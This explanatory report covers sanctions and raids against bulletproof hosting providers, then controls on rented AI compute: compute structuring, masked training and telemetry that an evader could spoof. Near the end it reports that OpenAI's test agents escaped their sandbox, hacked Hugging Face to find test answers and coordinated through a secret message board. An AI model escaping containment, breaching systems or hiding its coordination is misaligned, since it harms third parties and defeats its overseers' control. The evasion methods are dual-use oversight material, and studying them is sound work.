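The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers American sanctions. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, which announced sanctions on the Russian host Aeza, explains their effects. Anyone in the United States who holds the host's money or other property must freeze it and report it to OFAC. Americans may not supply the host with funds, goods or services, or accept any from it, so even an American with a lawful website on Aeza's servers can no longer pay the bill without a licence. The ban extends to transactions that only pass through the United States, so it can cover a dollar payment between two foreigners.

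The freeze also covers any company in which designated persons together own at least half. The Treasury named three men who each owned 33% of Aeza Group. Any two of them held 66%, so designating two would have blocked the group even if the Treasury had not listed it. The rule would also immediately block any new company that two of them owned in equal shares. But the rule applies only to ownership, so if the owners put the new company in a friend's name, suppliers have no entry to check it against until the Treasury finds and lists it.

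According to The Republic's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, a bank that violates the sanctions risks enforcement action or being sanctioned itself. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* marks Aeza's leaders as a "secondary sanctions risk", meaning the United States may sanction foreigners, including suppliers, who do significant business with them, even if no American takes part.

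European sanctions similarly freeze a listed person's assets and forbid people in the EU from making "economic resources" available to that person, directly or indirectly.

### Why suppliers obey

A transit network that receives a complaint about a host can forward it, ask for more evidence or reply that it only carries traffic. None of these responses protects the network once the host is on a sanctions list, because dealing with the host is itself the offence, whatever the host's customers are doing. In the United States, civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so OFAC can fine a supplier that did not know whom it was serving. In Taamneh and Cox, by contrast, the Supreme Court protected companies that knew a good deal about misuse and did little about it.

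The supplier's side of the earlier model becomes simple. Dropping one customer costs it that customer's payments, *A*, and almost nothing else, so it should do so when

*r* × *D* > *A*

where *r* is the yearly chance of a penalty and *D* its size. A data centre that earns $50,000 a year from the host and could face a $1m penalty (both figures are invented) should drop the host once *r* passes 5%. Where the penalty is prison for the director, few directors will do the sum at all.

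Sanctions give the host itself much less reason to improve. A sanctioned host loses its suppliers even if it removes abusive customers, unless it can get off the list. The Treasury says the aim is "to bring about a positive change in behavior" and invites petitions for removal, but none of the bulletproof hosts designated since 2025 appears to have won removal by curbing abuse. If sanctions work against such hosts, they do so by making the business hard to run.

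OFAC can list a host without first proving its case in court, and it also reviews any request to lift the designation. Spamhaus handles its blocklist the same way.

### The designations

| Date | Business | Designated by | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Zservers | US, UK, Australia | LockBit ransomware |
| 20 May 2025 | Stark Industries | EU | Russian cyberattacks and disinformation |
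| 29 May 2025 | Funnull | US | Fake investment websites |
| 1 July 2025 | Aeza Group | US | Ransomware, password theft, a drug market |
| 19 November 2025 | Media Land | US, UK, Australia | Ransomware and attacks that flood websites with traffic |
| July 2026 | First VPN | US | Hiding the source of ransomware attacks |

In 2025, the United States, United Kingdom and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, a hosting company that leased internet addresses to people who carried out LockBit ransomware attacks, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Associated Press (2025) reports that LockBit attacks had extracted more than $120m from thousands of victims. The United States sanctioned the company and two administrators. The UK also sanctioned XHOST, a British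 front company, and six of Zservers' members, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*.

LockBit was also a customer of Media Land, according to the National Crime Agency. The agency says Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, had served criminals for almost a decade under the name Yalishanda. It isn't clear whether the gang turned to Media Land after February 2025 or had used both hosts all along.

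Media Land is also a harder target. SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers* lists Data Center Kirishi among its sister companies and subsidiaries. If the group runs its own building in Russia, Western sanctions cannot get it evicted, and pressure has to target the services it still buys abroad, probably transit, IP addresses and payment services.

### Aeza changes its network

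Before the United States sanctioned Aeza, Russian police had arrested two of its owners for hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market, leaving the third to run the company.

The Treasury sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025. Nine days later a company called Hypercore received a new network number, and on 20 July the threat-intelligence firm Silent Push saw Aeza's addresses begin to move there. Hypercore soon had over 2,100 addresses, an unusually large number for a new network. Silent Push could not tell at the time whether Aeza had renamed itself or handed the business to a close ally.

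The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, on 19 November. Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* reports that, according to OFAC, Aeza used Hypercore to move its addresses and hide its connection with them. The governments also sanctioned Aeza's new director and a man accused of setting up new companies and payment methods for Aeza, and identified further front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

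The new network had operated for four months without appearing on any sanctions list. A supplier could have refused Aeza in July and legally connected Hypercore in August. The gap would be shorter if governments listed front companies as quickly as security companies find them, but Silent Push needed only a change in routing data to raise a suspicion, while OFAC has to be ready to defend its decision.

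On the day of the November designations, the United States, its four closest intelligence partners and the Netherlands issued the guidance on bulletproof hosting that CISA helped to write. Sanctions concern people who do business with a host. The guidance is for everyone else whose network its traffic reaches, and it is voluntary. SecurityWeek summarises the advice:

- keep a list of malicious addresses and networks, and compare it with an analysis of the network's own traffic;
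- review the list regularly, with automated help, and record what the filters do;
- share findings with other operators;
- tell customers about the filters, and offer them filters that they can apply themselves.

Aeza's case shows why the reviews matter. A network that had blocked only Aeza's old network number in early July would have accepted traffic from the same addresses three weeks later under Hypercore's number. Blocking the address ranges too would have stopped that traffic, but it would not stop a host that leases new addresses.

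### Funnull and the clouds

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* alleges that Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals. In a typical scam, a stranger befriends the victim and recommends an investment site that displays fake profits. Americans reported losing over $200m on sites linked to Funnull, an average of more than $150,000 each, which implies roughly 1,300 reports. Funnull also supplied web designs and many similar domain names, so that criminals could quickly reopen a site after a cloud company removed it.

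Silent Push had called Funnull's business "infrastructure laundering" in February 2025 and named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure among the clouds, according to The Hacker News' *Romance Baiting Scams Tied to Crypto Fraud* (2025). A scam site on an Amazon address is hard to block without also blocking other customers' sites, which is what made the Spanish football blocks so destructive. Designation avoids that problem because it forbids Amazon to deal with Funnull but doesn't affect Amazon's other customers.

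Amazon still has to find Funnull's accounts. The FBI published technical details of Funnull's addresses on the day of the designation, which helps identify the accounts it had then, but a reseller can open new ones under other names. In principle, strict liability makes cloud providers responsible for accounts they miss, which gives them a reason to check identities even without a Commerce rule. It is unclear whether they have done more checking. According to CPO Magazine, Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam predicts that such cases will eventually make them do so, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that they have started.

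First VPN let customers send their traffic through its servers to hide where it came from, and it advertised that it kept no records and did not cooperate with the police. According to The Hacker News, the Treasury says its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, used at least two false identities to buy servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of abuse complaints. If so, complaints had made some suppliers wary, but their identity checks were too weak to keep him out. The Treasury has published the two names, so suppliers can now search for them, but Rashevskyi could presumably use a new one.

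European and North American authorities dismantled First VPN in May 2026, two months before the Treasury's designation. The designation did not cause the closure, but it may make a revival harder.

### How the address registry applies sanctions

A hosting company that changes its name usually wants to keep its IP addresses, and it needs its regional registry to do so. RIPE NCC, the Netherlands-based registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, used to hold that sanctions did not cover IP addresses and network numbers because they were not economic resources. In 2020 it asked the Dutch foreign ministry, which disagreed.

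CENTR, an association of domain registries, reported from one of its meetings that RIPE NCC's lawyers still thought the ministry was wrong. RIPE NCC changed its practice anyway. Dutch prosecutors were pressing for stricter enforcement, and violations carry fines and up to five years in prison. Few suppliers have so clearly changed their conduct because of legal risk while disagreeing that the law required it.

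RIPE NCC freezes the registration of a sanctioned holder's resources but not their use (RIPE NCC, 2026). The host can still announce its addresses, and its servers stay online, but it cannot acquire more addresses or transfer its existing ones to another company. A freeze would therefore hinder the kind of move that Aeza made, if it came before the transfer.

RIPE NCC's enforcement of sanctions has two gaps. It must comply with EU sanctions, but an American listing such as Aeza's does not in itself oblige it to act. It also has to recognise that a holder is sanctioned, which is difficult when the company is a front. In its first report on sanctions, the registry counted two affected members, one in Syria and one in Iran. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported newly freezing the resources of seven members and three other holders (RIPE NCC, 2026). It also cleared a member whose case was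 "on hold" and unfroze that member's resources, which suggests that it freezes resources in doubtful cases while it checks them. It does not name the holders, so outsiders cannot see which hosts are among them.

### Stark Industries escapes

Stark Industries is the best-documented case, because security companies tracked its network before and after the EU acted. Two Moldovan brothers, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, registered it in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. A pro-Russian group soon used it to flood European websites with junk traffic. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* calls Stark a pass-through company, meaning that its customers were really dealing with PQ Hosting, the brothers' main business.

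On 20 May 2025 the EU designated Stark and both brothers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) says the EU also designated PQ Hosting, but Recorded Future, which reproduces the entries, found PQ Hosting mentioned only in the reasons given for the listings. The brothers' ownership may still have brought PQ Hosting under the sanctions, although it had no entry of its own for suppliers to check.

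By then Stark had moved most of what mattered. Recorded Future reconstructs the sequence from public registry records and news reports.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Stark transfers address ranges to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company registered in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers will be on the next list |
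| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in RIPE NCC's records |
| 16 May | PQ Hosting Plus holds Stark's network number, AS44477 |
| 20 May | The EU designates Stark and the brothers |
| 29 May | PQ Hosting announces that it has become THE.Hosting, under new owners; address ranges begin moving to a Dutch company, WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has a network number of its own, AS209847 |

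The leak gave the brothers twelve days' warning, and the steps of 13 and 16 May look like a response to it. The transfers to Moscow came almost a month before the leak, so it cannot explain them. Either the brothers had heard something earlier, as Recorded Future suspects, or they had another reason for separating their Russian business.

Recorded Future concludes that the sanctions were "largely ineffective" and partly blames RIPE NCC for not intervening. The blame seems only half fair. The registry had no sanctions to apply before 20 May, and by then Stark's network number was in another company's name. It would have had to work out within nine days that PQ Hosting Plus belonged to the brothers, a link that people made from a reused phone number, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It had a better chance in late June, when WorkTitans applied for its own network number. By then PQ Hosting's public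 announcement was almost four weeks old, and WorkTitans was an odd applicant because its website presented it as a recruitment agency but had a vacancies page that did not work.

The EU also did not sanction MIRhosting, a Dutch company. In May 2024 KrebsOnSecurity had identified MIRhosting and PQ Hosting as Stark's two main routes to the internet. WorkTitans then got all its connectivity from MIRhosting, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), and the man behind WorkTitans had used a MIRhosting email address.

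### What the traffic did

GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* gives the best evidence on whether anything besides the owner changed. GreyNoise runs sensors that record machines scanning the internet, often in search of weaknesses. It compared traffic from Stark's old network number with traffic from WorkTitans' new one.

The old network was busiest between 18 August and 15 September 2025, three months after the EU's decision. Its activity dropped sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost ended by 10 November. The new network was quiet until the middle of August, became busier from 25 August and stayed active after the old one had emptied. The types of activity GreyNoise recorded were virtually the same on both networks. Of the 35 VPN services it had found on the old network, 24 were on the new one, plus nine others. Technical traits that identify a machine's hardware and operating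 system also overlapped.

Another host might attract similar customers by coincidence, but it would hardly have taken over the same address ranges as well. Together, the registry records and the traffic are strong evidence that this was one business with a new name. They do not establish who controlled it, which is for the courts to decide.

GreyNoise's sensors detect scanning, but the EU had sanctioned Stark for attacks and disinformation, so the data cover only part of the problem. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant examined pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections, 13 to 19 November 2025, and found that the attackers used the WorkTitans and MIRhosting networks most. MIRhosting replied that its traffic had shown no unusual peaks that week and that it had received no complaints before the article appeared.

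Not every customer stayed, and eleven of the VPN services had not followed by the time GreyNoise wrote. An anonymous KrebsOnSecurity reader who runs servers reported a large fall in malicious traffic from Stark and no matching rise at its successors. The reader said most of the traffic had moved to unrelated hosts. Nobody can check that account, but if it is right, the sanctions frightened some of Stark's customers into moving, and they continued the abuse from other hosts.

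### The Dutch raids

On 18 May 2026, nearly a year after the EU's decision, the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested a 57-year-old man from Amsterdam and a 39-year-old from The Hague on suspicion of breaking the sanctions. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* quotes FIOD as saying that much of the sanctioned host's equipment passed to a Dutch front company whose director and indirect owner was the Amsterdam man. A second Dutch company, owned by the other suspect, allegedly kept the servers connected to the internet. FIOD describes the front company as newly established, but KrebsOnSecurity had found incorporation papers for WorkTitans from 2019.

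Investigators searched three business premises and two data centres and took away more than 800 servers, Willkie (2026) reports.

No court has convicted either man. KrebsOnSecurity identifies the younger one as Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting. He denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans "before the sanctions appeared". In the registry, the address ranges began moving to WorkTitans nine days after the EU's decision, which does not quite fit his account. But machines and contracts can change hands before anyone updates a registry, so the records do not disprove it. Even an early transfer might not be a defence if the brothers kept control, and FIOD's use of the word "front" suggests it intends to show that they did.

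FIOD suspects the second company of making economic resources available to a sanctioned company. The case matters to suppliers outside the Netherlands because the second company supplies connectivity, like the transit networks that Spamhaus had been pressing for years. When asked about Stark in 2024, Nesterenko said it was one client of many and that MIRhosting had received no actionable complaints. That answer would not help against such a charge. MIRhosting paused its services to WorkTitans after the newspaper's article, calling this a precaution. The article and the arrests came so close together that it is hard to say which prompted the pause.

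After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers whose data was on the seized machines that it was permanently lost. The company's message did not mention any arrangement by the Dutch authorities to have lawful customers' files returned, as the court arranged in the Pricewert case. Nesterenko argues that damaging a legitimate company "will harm many people who have done nothing wrong". The harm to those customers does not depend on whether he is innocent.

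### Virtualine

The US Justice Department announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain on 28 October 2026. Virtualine was a Russian-speaking bulletproof host that also traded under at least five other names. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* quotes its advertising on criminal forums, where it boasted about how much abuse it had ignored.

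Prosecutors say that from January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a victim's lawyer all warned Virtualine that a forum on its servers was distributing child sexual abuse material. They say Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a new site, although its own rules forbade such content.

In March, Virtualine began to sell an "additional protection plan". If the police sent an official request about a customer, Virtualine promised to move the customer's servers to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch them back on. Hosts such as Aeza had used front companies to protect themselves, but Virtualine offered one to each customer for a fee, so the threat of a police request brought in revenue. In the earlier model, more official attention would have increased *A*.

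The Dutch police seized dozens of the provider's servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg, going further than a domain seizure, which would only have taken down its website. Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that this took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave the police data on more than 3,000 customers. Losing the data may hurt criminal customers more than losing the servers, because they can rent new servers in minutes, but the police still have the data and say they will use it in further investigations.

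Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain, disputing the allegations and assuring followers that their data was safe. It said it "could rebrand, build a new website, and carry on", perhaps within a day. Parts of the network it used remained reachable, but Silent Push found that few other networks still had a route to it, which usually means the operator is in serious trouble.

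*FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, judged that the operation had disrupted Virtualine but not shut it down. Customers might still be able to reach the underlying machines. The article notes that no arrests or charges were mentioned, so the letter's writer may well be free to carry out its threat.

### Closures, abuse and other providers' controls

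Action against a host can close the company, reduce abuse or make other providers tighten their controls. Most of the evidence from these two years concerns companies and their networks. First VPN closed, Aeza and Stark continued under other names, and Virtualine was badly damaged at the end of October.

More broadly, Silent Push knows of 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their network numbers in the twelve months before the Virtualine seizure. Those losses are disruptive for businesses that sell reliability, but the count does not show how many of the hosts closed. If all 50 got replacements in five business days, the slower end of CISA's estimate, they lost a total of 250 business days, about the same as one host being offline for a year. If half of them closed, the effect was far larger. The count would be much more useful if Silent Push followed each host for six months afterwards and recorded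 how many came back and how many of their old customers they kept.

There is less evidence on abuse. GreyNoise's data come closest to measuring it, and they show that scanning continued at Stark's successor. The data end before the Dutch raids, which took far more from the business than the sanctions had. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attacks before and after May 2026.

Payments could provide a test of the Virtualine seizure's effect. TRM found that Virtualine received close to a fifth of the criminal money flowing to the bulletproof hosts in its 2026 data, more than any other host. If total payments to such hosts fall by about that much and stay down, the seizure removed some demand. If other hosts' income rises to fill the gap, the customers have moved. This test would measure spending on hosting, not harm to victims, since a ransomware gang that pays twice as much for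 its servers may attack just as many hospitals.

The clearest sign of other companies becoming stricter is RIPE NCC's policy change, but RIPE NCC is a registry and doesn't rent out servers. MIRhosting's pause concerned one customer and came when its director was already in trouble. To find out whether the arrests frightened other companies, researchers could identify Dutch hosts and transit networks that served similar resellers in early 2026, count how many dropped them after 18 May, and compare the results with those for companies in countries where no director had been arrested. The Dutch police say that the vast majority of the country's hosting companies already take measures against criminals, so any change would have to appear among the remaining careless and tolerant companies.

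## 2023–2026: what changes when the capacity can train or run frontier models

The hosts that governments sanctioned and raided in 2025 and 2026 mostly rented out ordinary servers, and customers used those servers to reach other people over the internet. A customer who rents AI chips to train a frontier model doesn't need to reach anyone, and can finish before anyone outside the data centre knows. Running a finished model, by contrast, may take only one server.

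| | Ordinary hosting | Frontier training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to be reachable | Constant, because victims must connect | Only to load data and collect the model | Constant for a public service, slight for private use |
| Size | One cheap virtual server | Tens of thousands of chips for months | Eight chips for one copy of a large model |
| Visibility | Victims see it, but the host may not | The provider can hardly miss it, but outsiders see little | A public service is easy to find, a private copy is not |
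| Ease of moving | Minutes | Hard, because another large cluster must be free | Easy for anyone who has the model's file |
| Number of suppliers | Hundreds | Probably fewer than ten clouds | Many |

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 submission to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan estimated the resources needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's AI order required a report. The run would take 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 60 days at 40% of their full speed. At $5 per chip per hour, it would cost about $350m. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 such chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. By contrast, according to *Cloud as an Attack Platform* (2020), an attacker needed only valid card details to open an ordinary cloud account, and some websites offered fake card numbers.

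The number of possible suppliers differs just as much. MaxiDed's merchants could draw on 394 hosts. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run in 2023. American technology companies owned most of these, and only a minority of the total housed AI chips. A developer who loses 48,000 chips has to find another supplier with that many to spare, whereas a phisher can replace a lost server the same day.

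### Why blocking hardly touches training

During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the data centre, so they can keep working if other networks block the provider's addresses. The customer needs an outside connection mainly to load the training data, send instructions and download the finished model. Heim and Egan list low outside traffic among the signs that could help a provider recognise a training run.

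Taking it away is quick. Suppose the model is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

and over one of 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband, it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At the faster speed, the customer can download the model in just over 13 minutes, less than half the time Italian internet providers have to apply a piracy block. Even at the slower speed, the download takes only one more day for a customer who has spent two months training the model. If every transit network but one drops the provider, the customer can still get the model out with a single transfer over the remaining network. The customer could also collect it on a disk.

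Loading the training data takes longer. If it came to 60 terabytes (an invented figure), loading would take about 13 hours at the faster speed and 56 days at the slower one. Losing its fast connections would therefore hurt a provider more before a training run than after it, though a customer can send data in on disks by courier, too.

Phishing and spam don't have this protection. A phishing page has to load for every victim, and a botnet needs regular instructions. When McColo lost its transit in 2008, spam volume fell by half or more almost at once.

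In the model, *p* (the share of lawful revenue that blocking would remove) is low for a company that rents out chips for training, because its customers would hardly notice a block. The revenue from an abuser, *A*, can also be much larger. If one abusive customer pays $350m and lawful customers pay $1bn, blocking would have to remove more than 35% of the lawful revenue for the provider to gain by turning the abusive customer away, even if controls cost nothing.

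### Why inference is harder to confine

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish these for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Suppose an open-weight model has 1.05 trillion parameters, and each takes up 4 bits, or half a byte. The file then takes up

1.05 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, so the model fills less than half, leaving the rest for handling requests. The model would also fit in eight of the older 80 GB H100s, with 115 GB left over. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, eight H100s would cost $40 an hour.

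A model that fits in one server's memory may still run slowly, and one server could not support a popular chatbot. But one server could be enough for a gang that wants a model to write fraudulent messages or look for flaws in other people's software. The gang also doesn't have to train a large model. Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that removing the safety training from an open-weight model can be easy and cheap.

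An inference service that sells to the public is easier to find than a private copy of a model. Heim and Egan describe a constant flow of traffic to many addresses, which may dip at night when fewer people are awake. Customers must be able to reach the service, so blocking can hurt it as it hurts a web host. A private copy might exchange traffic with a single office, and its provider would see only another customer renting one server. If the provider closes the account, the customer can copy the 525 GB file to another server in seven minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

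A developer that keeps its model's parameters secret and sells access through its own service retains more control, and a government can pressure it directly. According to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models in June 2026 on national security grounds, and later lifted the restrictions. Such an order cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

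### Ending rented access

Heim and Egan argue that renting out chips leaves a government with more control than selling them. Export controls can determine which country a chip first goes to, but they have little effect on who gets it next and none on what the owner does with it. A cloud provider can refuse customers from particular countries, recheck the identities of those it accepts, and shut off their access at any time.

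Heim and Egan wanted the United States to monitor Chinese companies' rentals instead of banning them, so that it could track how much computing each country used and withdraw access quickly if a new generation of models proved dangerous. They would have refused large amounts of computing only to organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the US government considers a security risk. Heim and colleagues add that a provider can stop one job, or reduce the number of chips while it investigates, without closing the whole account.

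The argument works only if the provider is willing to shut off a customer. Heim and Egan's proposals imply this condition without stating it. They want legal duties partly because some companies follow only the letter of the law, which directors' duty to seek profit encourages. They also warn that American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign companies to escape strict rules. A tolerant provider could shut off a customer as easily as a strict one, but it has a reason not to. MaxiDed's upstream hosts could have switched off every abusive server, but they switched off fewer than a quarter before the lease ended.

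The effect of ending a customer's access to chips also depends on when the provider acts. Doing so in the first week of a training run can seriously damage the project if no other large cluster is free. Halfway through the run, the customer may have saved a copy of the partly trained model, which it can continue training elsewhere. Once the customer has downloaded the finished model, it keeps the model even if it loses access to the chips. Ending access to a single inference server delays the customer by little more than the time it takes to rent another.

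### Splitting a run to stay under the threshold

A developer could avoid attention by never renting enough computing from one provider to trigger a report. This is "compute structuring", named after the same trick with bank payments. Seferis and Fist describe three forms:

- Sequential jobs: the developer trains the model for a while on one account, then moves the partly trained model to another account or provider.
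- Parallel jobs: several accounts each train a copy on different data, and the copies regularly exchange what they have learned.
- Masking: the developer makes the training look like something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

Their method for detecting it rests on five assumptions.

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers record the computing and data traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
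3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so the method succeeds if it forces the developer to take three years or more.

The provider first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed at which the machines exchange data. It classifies a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds one or two as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be low, because small jobs can be parts of a large one. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴ operations if the law requires a report at 10²⁶.

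The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. Suppose a developer runs one job of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at each of five providers. No job reaches the legal threshold, but each exceeds 10²⁴, and they total 1.25 × 10²⁶. An inspector will investigate if the providers share their records, but otherwise each provider sees only a fifth of the run.

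Seferis and Fist conclude that the method can catch all three forms. Running jobs in sequence does not change their total computing. Masking can add fake activity but cannot reduce the computing that training needs. Parallel copies have to exchange data, which leaves evidence. These conclusions rest on analysis, and Seferis and Fist did not test the method on providers' records.

Seferis and Fist identify one exception: training in which the copies of the model hardly communicate. Experiments had reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. They think that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave visible traffic at frontier scale. A rough calculation supports them. If each copy sent a terabyte every 500 steps, and a step took ten seconds, it would send about 17 terabytes a day at regular intervals, which a provider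 looking for it would probably notice. But a 10-gigabit connection could easily carry that much, so customers may be able to split a run between providers well before they can hide it.

The assumption about identity seems weaker. The method adds up jobs by customer, so a developer that rents through apparently unconnected shell companies gets a separate total for each. Egan and Heim had suggested that providers share information to find customers who split their work, but shared records would link the shell companies only if they also showed who owned the companies.

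False alarms are another difficulty. Seferis and Fist want the threshold for operations per second set so low that a frontier training run below it would take three or four years. On Heim and Egan's figures, about 2,600 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in three years. Inspectors would therefore have to look at almost any customer with that many chips, including those who only run inference. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. Heim and colleagues, however, warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator.

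Rahman and Tajdari point out that the approach depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. They tested software that reads nine measurements from each chip every second, such as power use and temperature. Training uses about three times as much computing as inference on the same amount of text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. The software classified 98.2% of the samples correctly and averaged about 95% on previously unseen disguises. When the evader could study an earlier version of the software, the improved version caught only 43% to 87% of new disguises. These results are encouraging for providers, but the tests used no more than eight data-centre chips at a time, so they don't show how well the software would work on a frontier run.

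Heim and colleagues give a simpler reason to doubt that structuring would work. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere, and there may not be that many. But a developer content with a model slightly above the threshold would need only two. Training methods also improve, and Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and so could stay below a fixed threshold without structuring.

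The American reporting threshold lapsed with Biden's order in January 2025, so nobody currently needs to evade it. The US chip rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which measures the power of the chips instead of the number of operations in a training run.

### When the developer runs the data centre

These checks work best when the provider and the customer are separate companies, but many leading developers run their own data centres. A developer that owns or controls the data centre is both provider and customer, so the same managers decide whether to start, report or stop a risky run. In the model, *A* may then be the value of the company's next product rather than one customer's rent, because stopping the run may mean giving up that product.

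Heim and colleagues expect such companies to have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest spot checks, direct inspections, a whistleblower scheme, and operating licences for data centres. They would also consider making access to the newest chips depend on compliance, and using competition law to limit the closest partnerships between clouds and developers. These suggestions replace the provider's judgment with an outsider's, so they need a regulator with the staff and legal power to enter data centres.

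Remote monitoring is also harder when the developer owns the machines. In Rahman and Tajdari's analysis, a cloud customer cannot alter the provider's measurements, but an owner controls all the software and could send a regulator false ones. Their method would then need chips that protect and sign their own readings, and they leave the design of those chips as an open problem.

Other companies still supply the owner with chips, electricity and sometimes a building. A network that cuts off the owner's internet connection has little effect on training, for the reasons given above. It could interrupt a public chatbot, but it would also cut off its lawful users.

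### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how a developer's controls on its own work can fail. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous tasks, and that their test environment could reach the outside only through a server that fetched software packages. The models, running as agents that could take many steps on their own, found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to get onto the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and further unknown flaws.

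OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board.

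Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. According to Mediafax, its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that 17,000 attacks had come from various internet addresses within a very short time. Blocking one address would therefore have achieved little. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

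OpenAI could have found out earlier that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI was monitoring its customers more closely than its own experiments. Heim and colleagues had worried that a developer running its own machines would deliberately misreport. OpenAI seems to have been careless instead, but an independent provider might have caught that too.

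No blocklist publisher, network or supplier appears to have blocked or listed OpenAI, or any company that provides its servers, over the breach. They had little reason to, because the breach had ended by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would "partner" with Hugging Face on the response. Blocking OpenAI would also have cut off a large number of its users, and Cloudflare's size has protected it in the same way.

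Hugging Face instead put public pressure on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet the company. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Delangue publicly asked for complete records of the incident and $100m in computing to help Hugging Face's users defend themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting and promised a technical report. The report appeared in August and set out OpenAI's plans for tighter network limits, regular security tests and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. It is hard to say how much Delangue's demands influenced these plans, because OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent another escape.

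Hugging Face had meanwhile investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-source model, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Defenders, like attackers, can now do serious security work with models that no single company can switch off.

### Microsoft and the resale of stolen access

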